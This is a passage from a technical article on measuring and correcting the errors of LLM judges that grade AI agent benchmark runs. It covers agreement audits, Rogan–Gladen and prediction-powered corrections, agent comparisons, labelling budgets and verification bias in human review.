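| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.68 | 9 | 7 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 2 | 18 | 28 |

Claude and Qwen have similar kappas but err in opposite directions. Ma and colleagues chose Claude because they preferred a judge that rarely passes a failed run, and they advise reading its success rates as a lower bound. Gemini's count of successes was closest to the true number, but only because its 16 errors were split almost evenly between wrongly passed and wrongly failed runs.

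All these figures are quite uncertain because the samples are small. For example, two false passes among 56 failed runs is a rate of 3.6%, but the 95% interval is about 1% to 12%.

### Comparing the judge with a person

Agreement between human raters is supposed to show how well a judge could reasonably do. In the *MM-ToolSandBox* audit, pairs of experts agreed on 89.3% of runs (kappa 0.78), and the Claude judge agreed with the majority on 86% (kappa 0.71). Ma and colleagues call 0.78 a ceiling and note that their judge is close to it.

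The comparison flatters the judge somewhat. The majority of three experts is a steadier standard than any one of them, because the other two outvote a slip. An expert would therefore also score better against a majority than against a single colleague. How much better follows from the published figures. When three people give yes-or-no labels and don't all agree, exactly one of the three pairs matches. If u is the share of runs on which all three agreed,

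u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.893

so u is 0.84. The experts were unanimous on 84 runs and split on 16, and the average expert agreed with the majority on about 95% of runs. (This is slightly generous to the experts, since each one's vote counts towards the majority.) The judge managed 86%.

The judge can also be compared with one expert at a time, but the result depends on where its 14 errors fell. If they were all among the 16 split runs, the judge agreed with a single expert 90% of the time on average, as often as another expert would. That figure drops to 81% if the errors were all among the unanimous runs. Ma and colleagues don't report how the errors were divided. Any team with three raters per run can report the judge's agreement on unanimous and split runs separately, without collecting more ratings.

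### Counting runs instead of scores

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports very high agreement between its LLM judge and human experts on "200 score pairs". The judge scores every turn of a run on four qualities: whether the agent pursued the right goal, worked efficiently, used the available information and verified its results. Three experts scored 50 turns, two from each of 25 tasks, on the same four qualities, which gives the 200 pairs.

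Those pairs aren't 200 separate tests of the judge. If it misunderstands a turn, it will probably get several of the four scores wrong, and if it misunderstands the task, both turns may suffer. The formula for the effective size of a panel applies here too:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of scores, m is the number from each task and ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors within a task. Wu and colleagues don't report ρ. If it were 0.5, their 200 scores, eight from each task, would be worth about 44 independent ones. An agreement rate of 90% would then have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points instead of 4. To estimate the margin without guessing at ρ, a team can repeatedly resample whole tasks from its audit and see how much the result changes.

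The agreement rate also depends on whether it is measured on single criteria or on final verdicts. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone assistants on vague requests, such as booking the user's "usual restaurant". A judge marks about five criteria per run, and the run succeeds only if it meets them all. On 100 runs, the judge agreed with people on 95.7% of criteria and 97.0% of final verdicts.

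Only three of the 100 runs had a different final verdict, although about 20 would contain at least one judge error if the errors were scattered at random. Many of the errors must therefore have fallen in runs that failed on some other criterion anyway, or clustered in a few runs. A team that publishes the share of criteria met needs the agreement on criteria, and one that publishes success rates needs the agreement on runs.

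Wang and colleagues report agreement at three levels. Their 305 computer tasks contain 2,814 subgoals that must be completed in order. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether it was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and for people. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

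| Label for each step | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step is for | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge rated only 5.1% of subgoals infeasible, while the human annotators rated 15.3% infeasible. Reasoning widened the gap, since the same model's figure was 9.7% with reasoning switched off.

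Averaged over the four labels, the judge scored 82.0 and people scored 95.4. But the judge gave the right final status for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for people. A subgoal counts as complete if the agent completes it at any step, so most mistakes about feasibility and progress don't change the final status. For whole tasks, the judge's estimate of the share of subgoals completed was off by 7 percentage points on average, and people's by 4. Errors can cancel in this estimate, because wrongly crediting one subgoal offsets missing another. The judge is therefore accurate enough to report how far an agent got, but not whether it recognised an impossible instruction.

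### Reading published audits

The table adds one more audit, from *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks through conversation.

| Audit | Material | Raters per item | Human–human agreement | Judge–human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 100 runs | 3 | 89.3%, kappa 0.78 | 86%, kappa 0.71 |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 turns from 25 tasks | 3 | kappa 0.87, but see below | kappa 0.85 |
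| Ning and colleagues | 100 runs | 1 | none | 97.0% of runs, kappa 0.94 |
| Xue and colleagues | 48 outputs | 2 | 97.9% within 0.25 | 68.8% within 0.25 |
| *ATOD* | judge's scores | 1 | none | 94.0% overall, 81.6% on the most subjective measure |
| Wang and colleagues | every step of 305 tasks | 2 | 95.4 (step labels) | 82.0 (step labels) |

The highest agreement rate comes from *iPrefBench*, where two annotators each labelled a different half of the runs. No run has two human labels, so we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with the annotator 99% of the time or 90%. Having both annotators label even 20 of the same runs would have given a rough estimate. Each annotator may also have had habits that happened to match or differ from the judge's. The *ATOD* audit had only one auditor, so it also lacks a second human label, which matters most for the subjective measure. The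 81.6% agreement rate there could mean that the judge scores this measure poorly, or that two people would agree no more often.

The *PAST-Bench* result looks the worst but is easier to interpret. The two raters, who co-wrote the paper, used the judge's rubric and evidence and scored each output from 0 to 1. They gave identical scores to 40 of the 48 outputs and were within 0.25 of each other on 47. The judge, MiniMax-M2.7, was within 0.25 of their average on only 33 and differed from it by more than 0.5 on four. Since the raters agreed so well, vague questions can't explain most of the gap, though two colleagues who built a benchmark together may agree better than two outsiders would. Xue and colleagues conclude that the judge is not a substitute for human judgment.

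Errors of this size are large compared with the effects the benchmark measures. Letting an assistant keep its experience raised the average score by 0.13 for one model and 0.20 for another. The errors may still have little effect on these gains, because code scores many of the tasks, random errors shrink in an average, and a constant bias cancels out when each gain is the difference between two scores from the same judge. However, the judge would distort the gains if it graded assistants with saved experience more leniently than those without it, and 48 outputs are too few to rule that out.

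In the *ClawTrack* audit, the main text attributes the human agreement figure, a kappa of 0.87, to the experts who wrote the first rubrics, while the appendix attributes it to the three who scored the turns. If the main text is right, the audit doesn't report how well the human scorers agreed with each other.

Its other main result is a correlation of 0.91 between the judge's scores and the experts' average. A constant offset doesn't affect correlation, so a judge that scored every turn 0.1 too high could still reach 1.0. *ClawTrack* passes a run only if its process score is at least 0.60, and the strongest models average between about 0.60 and 0.67. A small bias in the judge's scores could therefore change whether many runs pass, so the average difference between judge and experts would be more useful than the correlation.

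### PaperBench and GDPval

OpenAI ran two better-known comparisons in 2025, both on work that takes experts hours to grade.

*PaperBench*, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), tests agents on reproducing the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Its rubrics, written with the help of the papers' authors, break the work into 8,316 requirements. To test the judge, the team had people grade partial reproductions of five papers and compared the judge's verdict on each requirement with theirs. The judge they adopted, o3-mini, reached a macro-F1 of 0.83 and cost about $66 per paper. The o1 model scored 0.84 but cost more than ten times as much.

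The number of requirements makes the test look larger than it is, because it covers only five submissions. That is too few to measure how the judge's errors vary from one agent to another, and a ranking depends on that variation.

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), covers documents, spreadsheets and other work products from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation choose the better of two versions of the same piece of work, without knowing who or what produced them. An automated grader based on GPT-5 does the same. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts.

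Guessing would achieve about 50% agreement. The grader was 16 points above that and the experts were 21 points above it, so the five-point gap means the grader had only about three quarters of the experts' advantage over chance. OpenAI did not consider the grader reliable enough to replace the experts.

Newer models have overtaken o3-mini and GPT-5, so these figures are not a reliable estimate of what a judge can do now. *OSWorld-Pro* provides more recent results, though for a different kind of work. GPT-5.6 Sol came within about three points of people in recognising completed subgoals but fell 30 points short in recognising infeasible ones. Some judges, such as Dücker and colleagues' verifier, also have better access to evidence. A new audit is still needed, because a better model with more access may make different mistakes.

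### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a rule in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* for deciding when agreement is high enough, which an agreement rate alone doesn't provide. Their test checks whether the judge could replace one of the human annotators. It needs at least three annotators who label the same items, but a sample of perhaps 50 to 100 items is enough.

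The procedure sets one annotator aside and uses the others as the standard. For each item, it compares how well the judge agrees with the others and how well the absent annotator agrees with them. The judge wins the item if it does at least as well as the annotator, and the annotator wins if the reverse is true, so a tie counts for both. Let ρ_judge and ρ_human be the shares of items that each wins. The judge beats this annotator if a statistical test supports

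ρ_judge > ρ_human − ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled but not expert, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The allowance is larger for experts because their time costs more.

The procedure then repeats this test for every annotator and corrects for multiple testing. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

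The counts published by Ma and colleagues are enough to apply this test to their Claude judge. In the worst case, all 14 of the judge's errors fell on runs where the experts were unanimous. The judge would then trail each expert by 8 or 9 percentage points and, with 100 runs, would pass at ε = 0.2 but fail at 0.15 or 0.1. If the errors fell on runs where the experts split, it would pass at all three values. Because the result depends on the allowance ε, evaluators should choose it before they see the data.

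A judge that passes can replace one annotator from that group on similar items, given the same rubric and information. Passing doesn't show that the judge is as good as the group's majority, that it treats all agents alike, or that the annotators were right.

Passing the test doesn't show that the judge examined the runs. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 runs, of which 90 succeed, and the judge passes every run. Each expert wins all 100 items and the judge wins 90. The gap of 0.10 is within the allowance of 0.2, and the result is statistically significant for all three experts, so a judge that can't detect failure passes the test. On a sample with equal numbers of successful and failed runs, the same judge would win only half the items and fail. Evaluators who use the test should therefore either balance the sample or give the rare verdict more weight, and should also publish the false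 passes and false fails.

### When experts disagree

Some disagreements happen because one rater missed a tool call, and that rater will change the label once someone points it out. Others happen because two careful people can read the rubric differently, and these need a clearer rubric and fresh labels. But experts can also see the same evidence, understand the rubric and still disagree.

Wang and colleagues found that people agreed less on progress and feasibility than on the other labels, and the judge did worst on these two. In their example, an agent adds a feature to a program and introduces a bug in the same step, so whether the step counts as progress depends on which one the rater is thinking of. Feasibility was similarly hard to label, since a menu option that nobody has found yet may or may not exist. The labellers in Im's customer-service study had similar trouble agreeing about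 policy.

Taking a majority vote on runs that experts disagree about turns them into ordinary right and wrong answers, which can produce odd results. Suppose that on every run 70% of experts would give one verdict and 30% the other. Two experts chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always gives the more popular verdict agrees with a random expert 70% of the time. The judge's rate is higher because it never gives the minority verdict, even though it has no better insight into the runs. This may partly explain why GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other in Zheng and colleagues' chat study.

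Keeping the individual votes is better. If three of five experts pass a run, the evaluators can record 0.6 and compare it with the judge's stated probability of success. Running the judge five times and counting its passes is a poor substitute, because the variation between its attempts need not reflect how much the experts disagree. Im's main judge almost never changed its verdict, so it would have looked almost certain even where the labellers were divided.

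The experts' votes may also split by group. For example, an airline's compliance officers may fail any refund outside the fare rules, while its customer-service managers accept sensible exceptions. Adding more raters won't resolve this disagreement, and the majority will depend on how many people from each group took part. The airline has to decide which standard the score should represent, or report the judge's agreement with each group separately.

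## Correcting an agent's score with human labels

An audit counts the judge's false passes and false fails on a sample of runs. Evaluators can use these counts to correct the agent's score on runs that nobody has read. There are two main ways to do this, and either can produce a less precise estimate than the human labels alone.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and the judge passes 500 of the runs. People then label a separate random sample of 300 of the agent's runs, and the judge scores those too.

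| | Humans: pass | Humans: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 90 | 60 |
| **Judge: fail** | 10 | 140 |

The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is 90 out of 100, or 0.9, and its specificity, q₀, is 140 out of 200, or 0.7. The unknown is θ, the share of all the agent's runs that humans would pass.

### Working back from the judge's pass rate

A judge can pass a run because the run is good and the judge recognises it, which happens on a share θq₁ of runs. It can also pass a bad run by mistake, which happens on a share (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). The expected pass rate p is the sum:

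p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

With the rates above, p = 0.6θ + 0.3. An agent that never succeeds scores 30%, and one that always succeeds scores 90%. The judge overstates success when θ is below 0.75 and understates it when θ is above 0.75. Two agents whose true success rates are 10 points apart will appear 6 points apart.

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

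Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. In the example, the formula gives (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.33, so the judge's 50% corresponds to a success rate of about 33%.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the run succeeded. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in p. Im's GPT-4.1 mini judge passed 98.5% of the runs that the official scoring passed and 92.3% of the runs that the official scoring failed, so its J was about 0.06. A chance fluctuation of one percentage point in that judge's pass rate would move the corrected score by 16 points.

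### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the score without using sensitivity or specificity. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and subtract the human verdict from the judge's verdict on each calibration run. A false pass gives +1, a false fail gives −1 and agreement gives 0. The mean error in the example is (60 − 10) / 300 = 0.167, and the corrected score is

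θ = 0.5 − 0.167 = 0.33.

The two methods agree here because the judge passed exactly half of the runs in both samples. Usually they will differ a little.

The subtraction also works unchanged for scores between 0 and 1. Rogan–Gladen needs an extension to handle grades with several levels, and Lee and colleagues supply one. The extension requires an error rate for every pair of true and judged grades, so it needs enough labelled runs at each level.

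There is also a weighted form of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for the luck of the draw:

θ = h + w(p − p_c)

Here h is the human pass rate in the calibration sample, p_c is the judge's pass rate in that sample, and p is the judge's pass rate on the other runs. If the judge passes a larger share of the 1,000 runs than of the 300, the 300 were probably harder than usual, and the estimate moves up. Setting the weight w to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels.

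Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the weight that gives the smallest variance. (This is not the team that built *KnowU-Bench*.) With n judged runs and m labelled ones, it is

w = n/(n + m) × θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

which comes to about 0.41 in the example. A better judge gets more weight, and a judge with a J of 0 gets none.

### When the judge makes the estimate worse

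All of these methods give 33% in the example, but their precision differs. Suppose the judge had, by chance, passed 53% of the 1,000 runs instead of 50%. Rogan–Gladen would divide the extra 3 points by 0.6 and raise the estimate by 5 points. Basic prediction-powered inference would raise it by 3 points, and the weighted form by 1.2. The estimate from the human labels alone would not change.

The sampling variances follow from the counts. For Rogan–Gladen, with m₁ runs that humans passed and m₀ that they failed, the variance is approximately

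[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

The variance of the estimate from basic prediction-powered inference is p(1 − p)/n + v/m, where v is the variance of the judge's error across runs. With human labels alone, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/m. The optimal weighting multiplies this human-only variance by 1 − ρ² × n/(n + m), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the humans'. In the example, ρ² is 0.32. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

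| Estimate | 95% margin | Human labels alone that would match it | Margin with unlimited judged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.093 | 98 | ±0.078 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±0.060 | 238 | ±0.051 |
| The 300 human labels alone | ±0.053 | 300 | ±0.053 |
| Optimally weighted prediction-powered inference | ±0.046 | 398 | ±0.044 |

A team that pays for 300 labels and then applies Rogan–Gladen gets the precision of 98. It would do better to ignore the judge and report that humans passed 100 runs out of 300. Having the judge score more runs hardly helps, as the last column shows, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration sample. (Lee and colleagues' published interval adds a few imaginary runs to each count to steady small samples, which makes the margin about 0.095.)

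Basic prediction-powered inference gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone because it replaces the variance of the human verdicts, 0.222, with the variance of the judge's errors, which is only slightly smaller at 0.206. It then adds the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate on the 1,000 runs.

Rogan–Gladen does even worse because it uses the two error rates from the calibration sample but ignores the share of runs that humans passed, a third, which is itself an estimate of θ. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large random samples, basic prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that no well-behaved method using the same data can be more precise than the optimal weighting. A team has to estimate the weight from the labels, so with a small sample the real margin will be slightly wider than the formula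 gives.

Chen and colleagues' test on real data illustrates the ordering, but it may also show how little a weak judge adds. They took human votes between chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, used a tenth of the votes for calibration, and estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, so they gave almost no information, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the weighted form. But each calibration sample contained only about 40 to 50 votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The comparison doesn't include the human votes alone, so it isn't evidence that the judges helped.

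Lee and colleagues do compare Rogan–Gladen with human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are both equal to q and the judge scores unlimited runs, Rogan–Gladen is more precise only if θ lies within

½ ± √(½ − 1/[4(2q − 1)²]).

The expression under the root is negative when q is below about 0.85, so Rogan–Gladen never wins in that range. At q = 0.9, it wins for success rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

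### What must stay the same between the two samples

Rogan–Gladen has one advantage that may outweigh its drawbacks, which is that it can work with labels from an older version of the agent. Suppose a team keeps the 300 labels from the old version and then improves the agent until it succeeds on 60% of tasks. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.9 and 0.7, the judge will pass 66% of the new runs. The table shows the estimate each method gives if the team reuses the old labels.

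| Estimate | Reported success rate (truth: 60%) | What must match between old and new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 60% | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 49% | The judge's mean error |
| Weighted form, w = 0.41 | 40% | The success rate, to the extent that the method relies on it |
| Human labels alone | 33% | The success rate |

This is the basis of Lee and colleagues' claim that Rogan–Gladen still works when the success rate differs between the calibration and test data. In their simulation, the true rate stayed at 50% in the test data and varied from 25% to 75% in the calibration data, and only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased. The property also helps when a team deliberately includes many failures in its calibration set, as Mohammadi did by planting faults.

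The claim depends on the judge making the same errors at the same rates on both sets of runs. In practice, when an agent's success rate changes, the kinds of mistakes it makes usually change too.

Suppose the old agent had 100 obvious failures and 100 subtle ones, and the judge caught 90 of the obvious failures and 50 of the subtle ones, which gives the specificity of 0.7. The developers then fix all the obvious failures. The new version succeeds on 67% of tasks, but only subtle failures remain, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.5 even though the judge itself has not changed. The judge passes 77% of the new runs. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates gives 78%, which is 11 points above the true success rate of 67%.

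Lee and colleagues acknowledge that features such as a response's length or style can change a judge's error rates. They suggest estimating the rates separately for groups of similar responses, correcting each group's score and then combining the corrected scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which builds the judge's error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate, offers a similar extension. Grouping helps only if the team knows which features matter, and it leaves fewer labels for each group.

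It is safer to label a fresh random sample of each new version's runs. The team can then use the more precise weighted form, because it no longer needs Rogan–Gladen's protection against a shift in success rates. The sample has to be random because the standard formulas don't apply if reviewers pick the runs that look suspicious, or keep labelling until the score looks right. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes that sampling doesn't depend on the preferences people have already expressed.

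### Comparing two agents

Suppose agents A and B both succeed on 50% of tasks. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, perhaps because B writes more confident messages after it fails. The judge then passes 60% of A's runs and 70% of B's, so B appears to lead by 10 points even though the two agents succeed equally often.

Correcting both scores with one agent's labels makes the false lead larger. Both scores go through the same formula, so the constant terms cancel:

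θ_B − θ_A = (p_B − p_A) / J

| Labels used for the correction | A's score | B's score | B's false lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| A's runs only | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| B's runs only | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| Equal numbers from both, pooled | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Each agent's own runs | 50% | 50% | None |

With 1,000 judged runs per agent and 300 labels from A, the 95% interval for B's lead would be about 9 to 24 points. The result would look significant, and judging more runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

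*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key supplied the true labels. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

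| Estimate | Maths (true lead: 0.3) | Biology (true lead: 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Weighted form, separate labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and the interval for the difference excluded zero by a wide margin, so the labels were enough to show that the two models needed separate corrections.

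In biology, the weighted form's estimate had the right direction but overstated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. The error probably came more from an unlucky split of the questions than from a bias in the method. Because the judge is so weak, the method gives the judge's verdicts very little weight, and the estimate mostly reflects the 239 questions in the calibration sample.

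In the maths result, the shared correction produced a confident lead for the wrong model even though the difference in J between the two models was only 0.12, with an interval that included zero. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference in J, but treats a small difference as necessary but not sufficient for sharing labels. A team would need about 90 labelled failures from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between specificities of 0.7 and 0.5, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

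Uncorrected comparisons are sometimes accurate by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points. These errors cancelled, so it estimated the gap between the models at 2.5 points, when the true gap was 2.6.

Uncorrected verdicts can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with humans. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated significance tests on uncorrected verdicts. With a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, the tests found a difference where none existed about 37% of the time, compared with the intended 5%. This can happen because a judge that is right on most runs may still make most of its errors in favour of one agent.

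### How many runs to label, and which ones

To estimate the success rate in the 1,000-run example to within 5 points, a team would need about 340 human labels if it used no judge. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, it would need about 230 labels with the optimal weighting, 320 with basic prediction-powered inference and 730 with Rogan–Gladen.

Lee and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which about 200 labels bring the full length of the interval below 0.1. But their judge has the same error rates as the one here and passes 30% of runs, the same share it would pass if every run had failed. The corrected score is therefore 0, and the interval is shorter because the part below 0 is cut off, so the example is a poor guide to the interval length for an agent that sometimes succeeds.

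They also advise on how to divide the labels between successful and failed runs. A team first labels about 10 of each to get rough error rates, and then aims for

m₀ ≈ m₁ × (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)].

The formula puts more failures in the sample when the judge is worse at recognising them. In the example, it gives about 190 failures and 110 successes, for a margin of 0.094, compared with 0.100 for an even split. But the random sample, with 200 failures and 100 successes, gave 0.093, and the best possible split, roughly 225 and 75, would lower the margin only to 0.092. The formula misses the best split because it is an approximation for judges that make few errors.

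It is also hard in practice to choose the proportions of successes and failures, because nobody knows whether a run succeeded until someone has labelled it. A team can choose them if it has planted faults or an older labelled set. If it instead selects runs by the judge's verdict, it will distort the error rates unless it weights the results. For example, if it labelled only runs the judge had passed, the measured specificity would be zero.

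Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels for each agent or condition, and his software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. These minimums keep the statistics valid, but they don't make the result precise. In the example, the optimal weighting would leave a margin of about 14 points with 30 labels. He also recommends a judge whose ρ² with humans is at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 not worth using. The judge in the example falls between these thresholds, at 0.32.

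The labels used for the correction must be separate from any used to improve the judge. If someone reads the disagreements and rewrites the judge's prompt to remove them, the judge will agree with the human labels more often on those runs than on new ones, and the correction will be too small. The correction can also be too small when a small sample shows perfect agreement. A judge with an error rate of nearly 10% could still have no disagreements in thirty runs, and prediction-powered inference would then estimate the agent's score as if the judge made no errors.

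### The limit on what a judge can save

With unlimited judge verdicts and the optimal weighting, n human labels give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This means that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the agent succeeds, ρ² can't exceed one half, so 300 labels with the judge give an estimate at most as precise as 600 without it.

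The bound matters most for strong agents. Take a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and unlimited runs to score.

| Agent's success rate | ρ² | Value of each human label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 2.8 labels |
| 92% | 0.34 | 1.5 labels |
| 97% | 0.17 | 1.2 labels |

The judge is equally good in every row, but as failures become rarer, a larger share of the runs it fails are really successes. When the agent succeeds on 97% of runs, that share is nearly four in five, so the judge's verdicts are little help in identifying which runs went wrong. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues saved even fewer labels than the theoretical limit allows.

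The limit applies only when the judge is no more accurate than the agent. Checking work can be much easier than doing it, so a judge that can open the database may be right on 98% of runs by an agent that succeeds on 60%. Such a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed by much more. The limit doesn't apply in the 1,000-run example either, because the judge was right on 77% of the labelled runs while the agent succeeded on 33%. Even so, 300 labels combined with that judge were only as useful as 398 labels without it.

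### The correction aims at the human verdict

All these methods estimate the share of runs that the human raters would pass. Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the truth and leave disagreement between raters to future work. If the raters are wrong in a consistent way, the corrected score will be wrong in the same way.

Suppose the raters in the example read only the transcripts, and 20 of the 100 runs they passed left no refund in the database. The agent's true success rate in the sample is 80 out of 300, or 27%, but every method gives 33%. More labels of the same kind would only narrow the margin of error around 33%.

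The correction can make the score less accurate when the judge is right and the human labels are wrong. If the judge could read the database, its 10 "false fails" might all be runs it correctly rejected because the refund was missing. Both methods would still count those verdicts as errors and raise the agent's score to compensate.

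## When human review supervises the judge

A statistical correction changes the reported success rate but not the judge's individual verdicts. Besides supplying labels for that correction, people can overturn verdicts, rewrite the judge's prompt or withdraw a score. A paper may use the term "human validation" even when the people involved could do none of these things, so readers have to check what those people did.

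### Four kinds of human involvement

| What people do | Example | Power over the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Write or check the tasks and the rubric | An airline's managers list what a refund reply must contain | None once judging begins |
| Score other runs or other qualities | Raters score politeness while the judge scores task success | None |
| Audit the judge once and report agreement | Experts label 100 runs and the team publishes a kappa | Only if a bad result would have a consequence |
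| Review verdicts and act on what they find | A reviewer overturns a pass because the database holds no refund | Direct |

Human review supervises a judge's scores only when the reviewers check those scores and can act on what they find. A judge can misapply even a careful rubric, and human ratings of politeness don't show whether the judge was right about how the agent handled refunds.

Human review supervises the judge only if the team states what it would have changed after a bad result. Ma and colleagues compared four models' judgments with expert labels and used the results to choose their judge, so the experts affected which model produced the scores. But if a team finishes its benchmark, measures 86% agreement between the judge and human raters, and publishes as planned, readers can't tell whether 60% agreement would have changed anything.

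The team could commit in advance to a rule, such as withdrawing the judge's scores if the judge passes more than 10% of the failed runs in the audit. The audit must include enough failed runs for the rule to work. A judge that passes 20% of failed runs overall would meet the 10% limit about one time in five if the audit had 20 failed runs, but less than one time in a hundred if it had 100.

Human review changed a published result on CORE-Bench, where an Anthropic researcher found the grading faults behind Claude Opus 4.5's low score. Fixing them and using a less restrictive setup raised the score by 53 points, but Anthropic doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Anthropic also reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found a fault in some of its own tasks. The tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so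 models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. The graders in these cases were not LLM judges, but people can supervise a judge in the same way.

### A power to override can still mislead

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and succeeds on 333. The judge passes 500 runs, 300 of which succeeded, and fails the other 500, 33 of which succeeded. The success rate based on the judge's verdicts is therefore 50%.

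The team now has people review all 500 runs that the judge failed. The reviewers make no mistakes and change the 33 good runs to passes. Even so, the reported success rate rises to 53%, further from the true rate of 33%.

This happens because the judge's two kinds of error partly cancel:

reported successes = true successes + false passes − false fails

Before the review, this was 333 + 200 − 33 = 500. Removing the 33 false fails leaves nothing to offset the 200 false passes.

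Epidemiologists call this problem verification bias. It occurs when a test's result decides who gets the definitive check, as when doctors biopsy only patients whose scans look suspicious and so never count the tumours that the scans missed. In the example, people upheld 467 of the 500 verdicts they reviewed, so the judge appears to be 93% accurate, but its accuracy over all 1,000 runs is 77%.

A team might understandably review the fails first. Anthropic advises developers to read transcripts from many runs, but much of its explanation concerns failures, where a transcript can show that the grader rejected a valid solution. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, failed a flight-booking task on τ²-bench after finding a policy loophole that gave the user a better result. Developers have more reason to contest a verdict like that than a pass their agent didn't earn.

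The bias can also give different scores to agents with identical results. If two agents both had the results above, and a team reviewed only its own agent's failures, that agent would lead by 53% to 50%.

The remedy is to review a random sample of both verdicts and apply the error rates to all the runs. With N₁ passes and N₀ fails,

θ = (N₁u + N₀v) / (N₁ + N₀)

where u is the share of reviewed passes that people uphold and v is the share of reviewed fails that they overturn. If people review 250 passes and 250 fails, they should uphold about 150 of the passes and overturn about 17 of the fails, which gives 33%.

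| What people review | Reviews | Reported success rate (truth: 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% |
| All the fails | 500 | 53% |
| All the passes | 500 | 30% |
| 250 random passes and 250 random fails | 500 | 33%, with a 95% margin of about 2 points |

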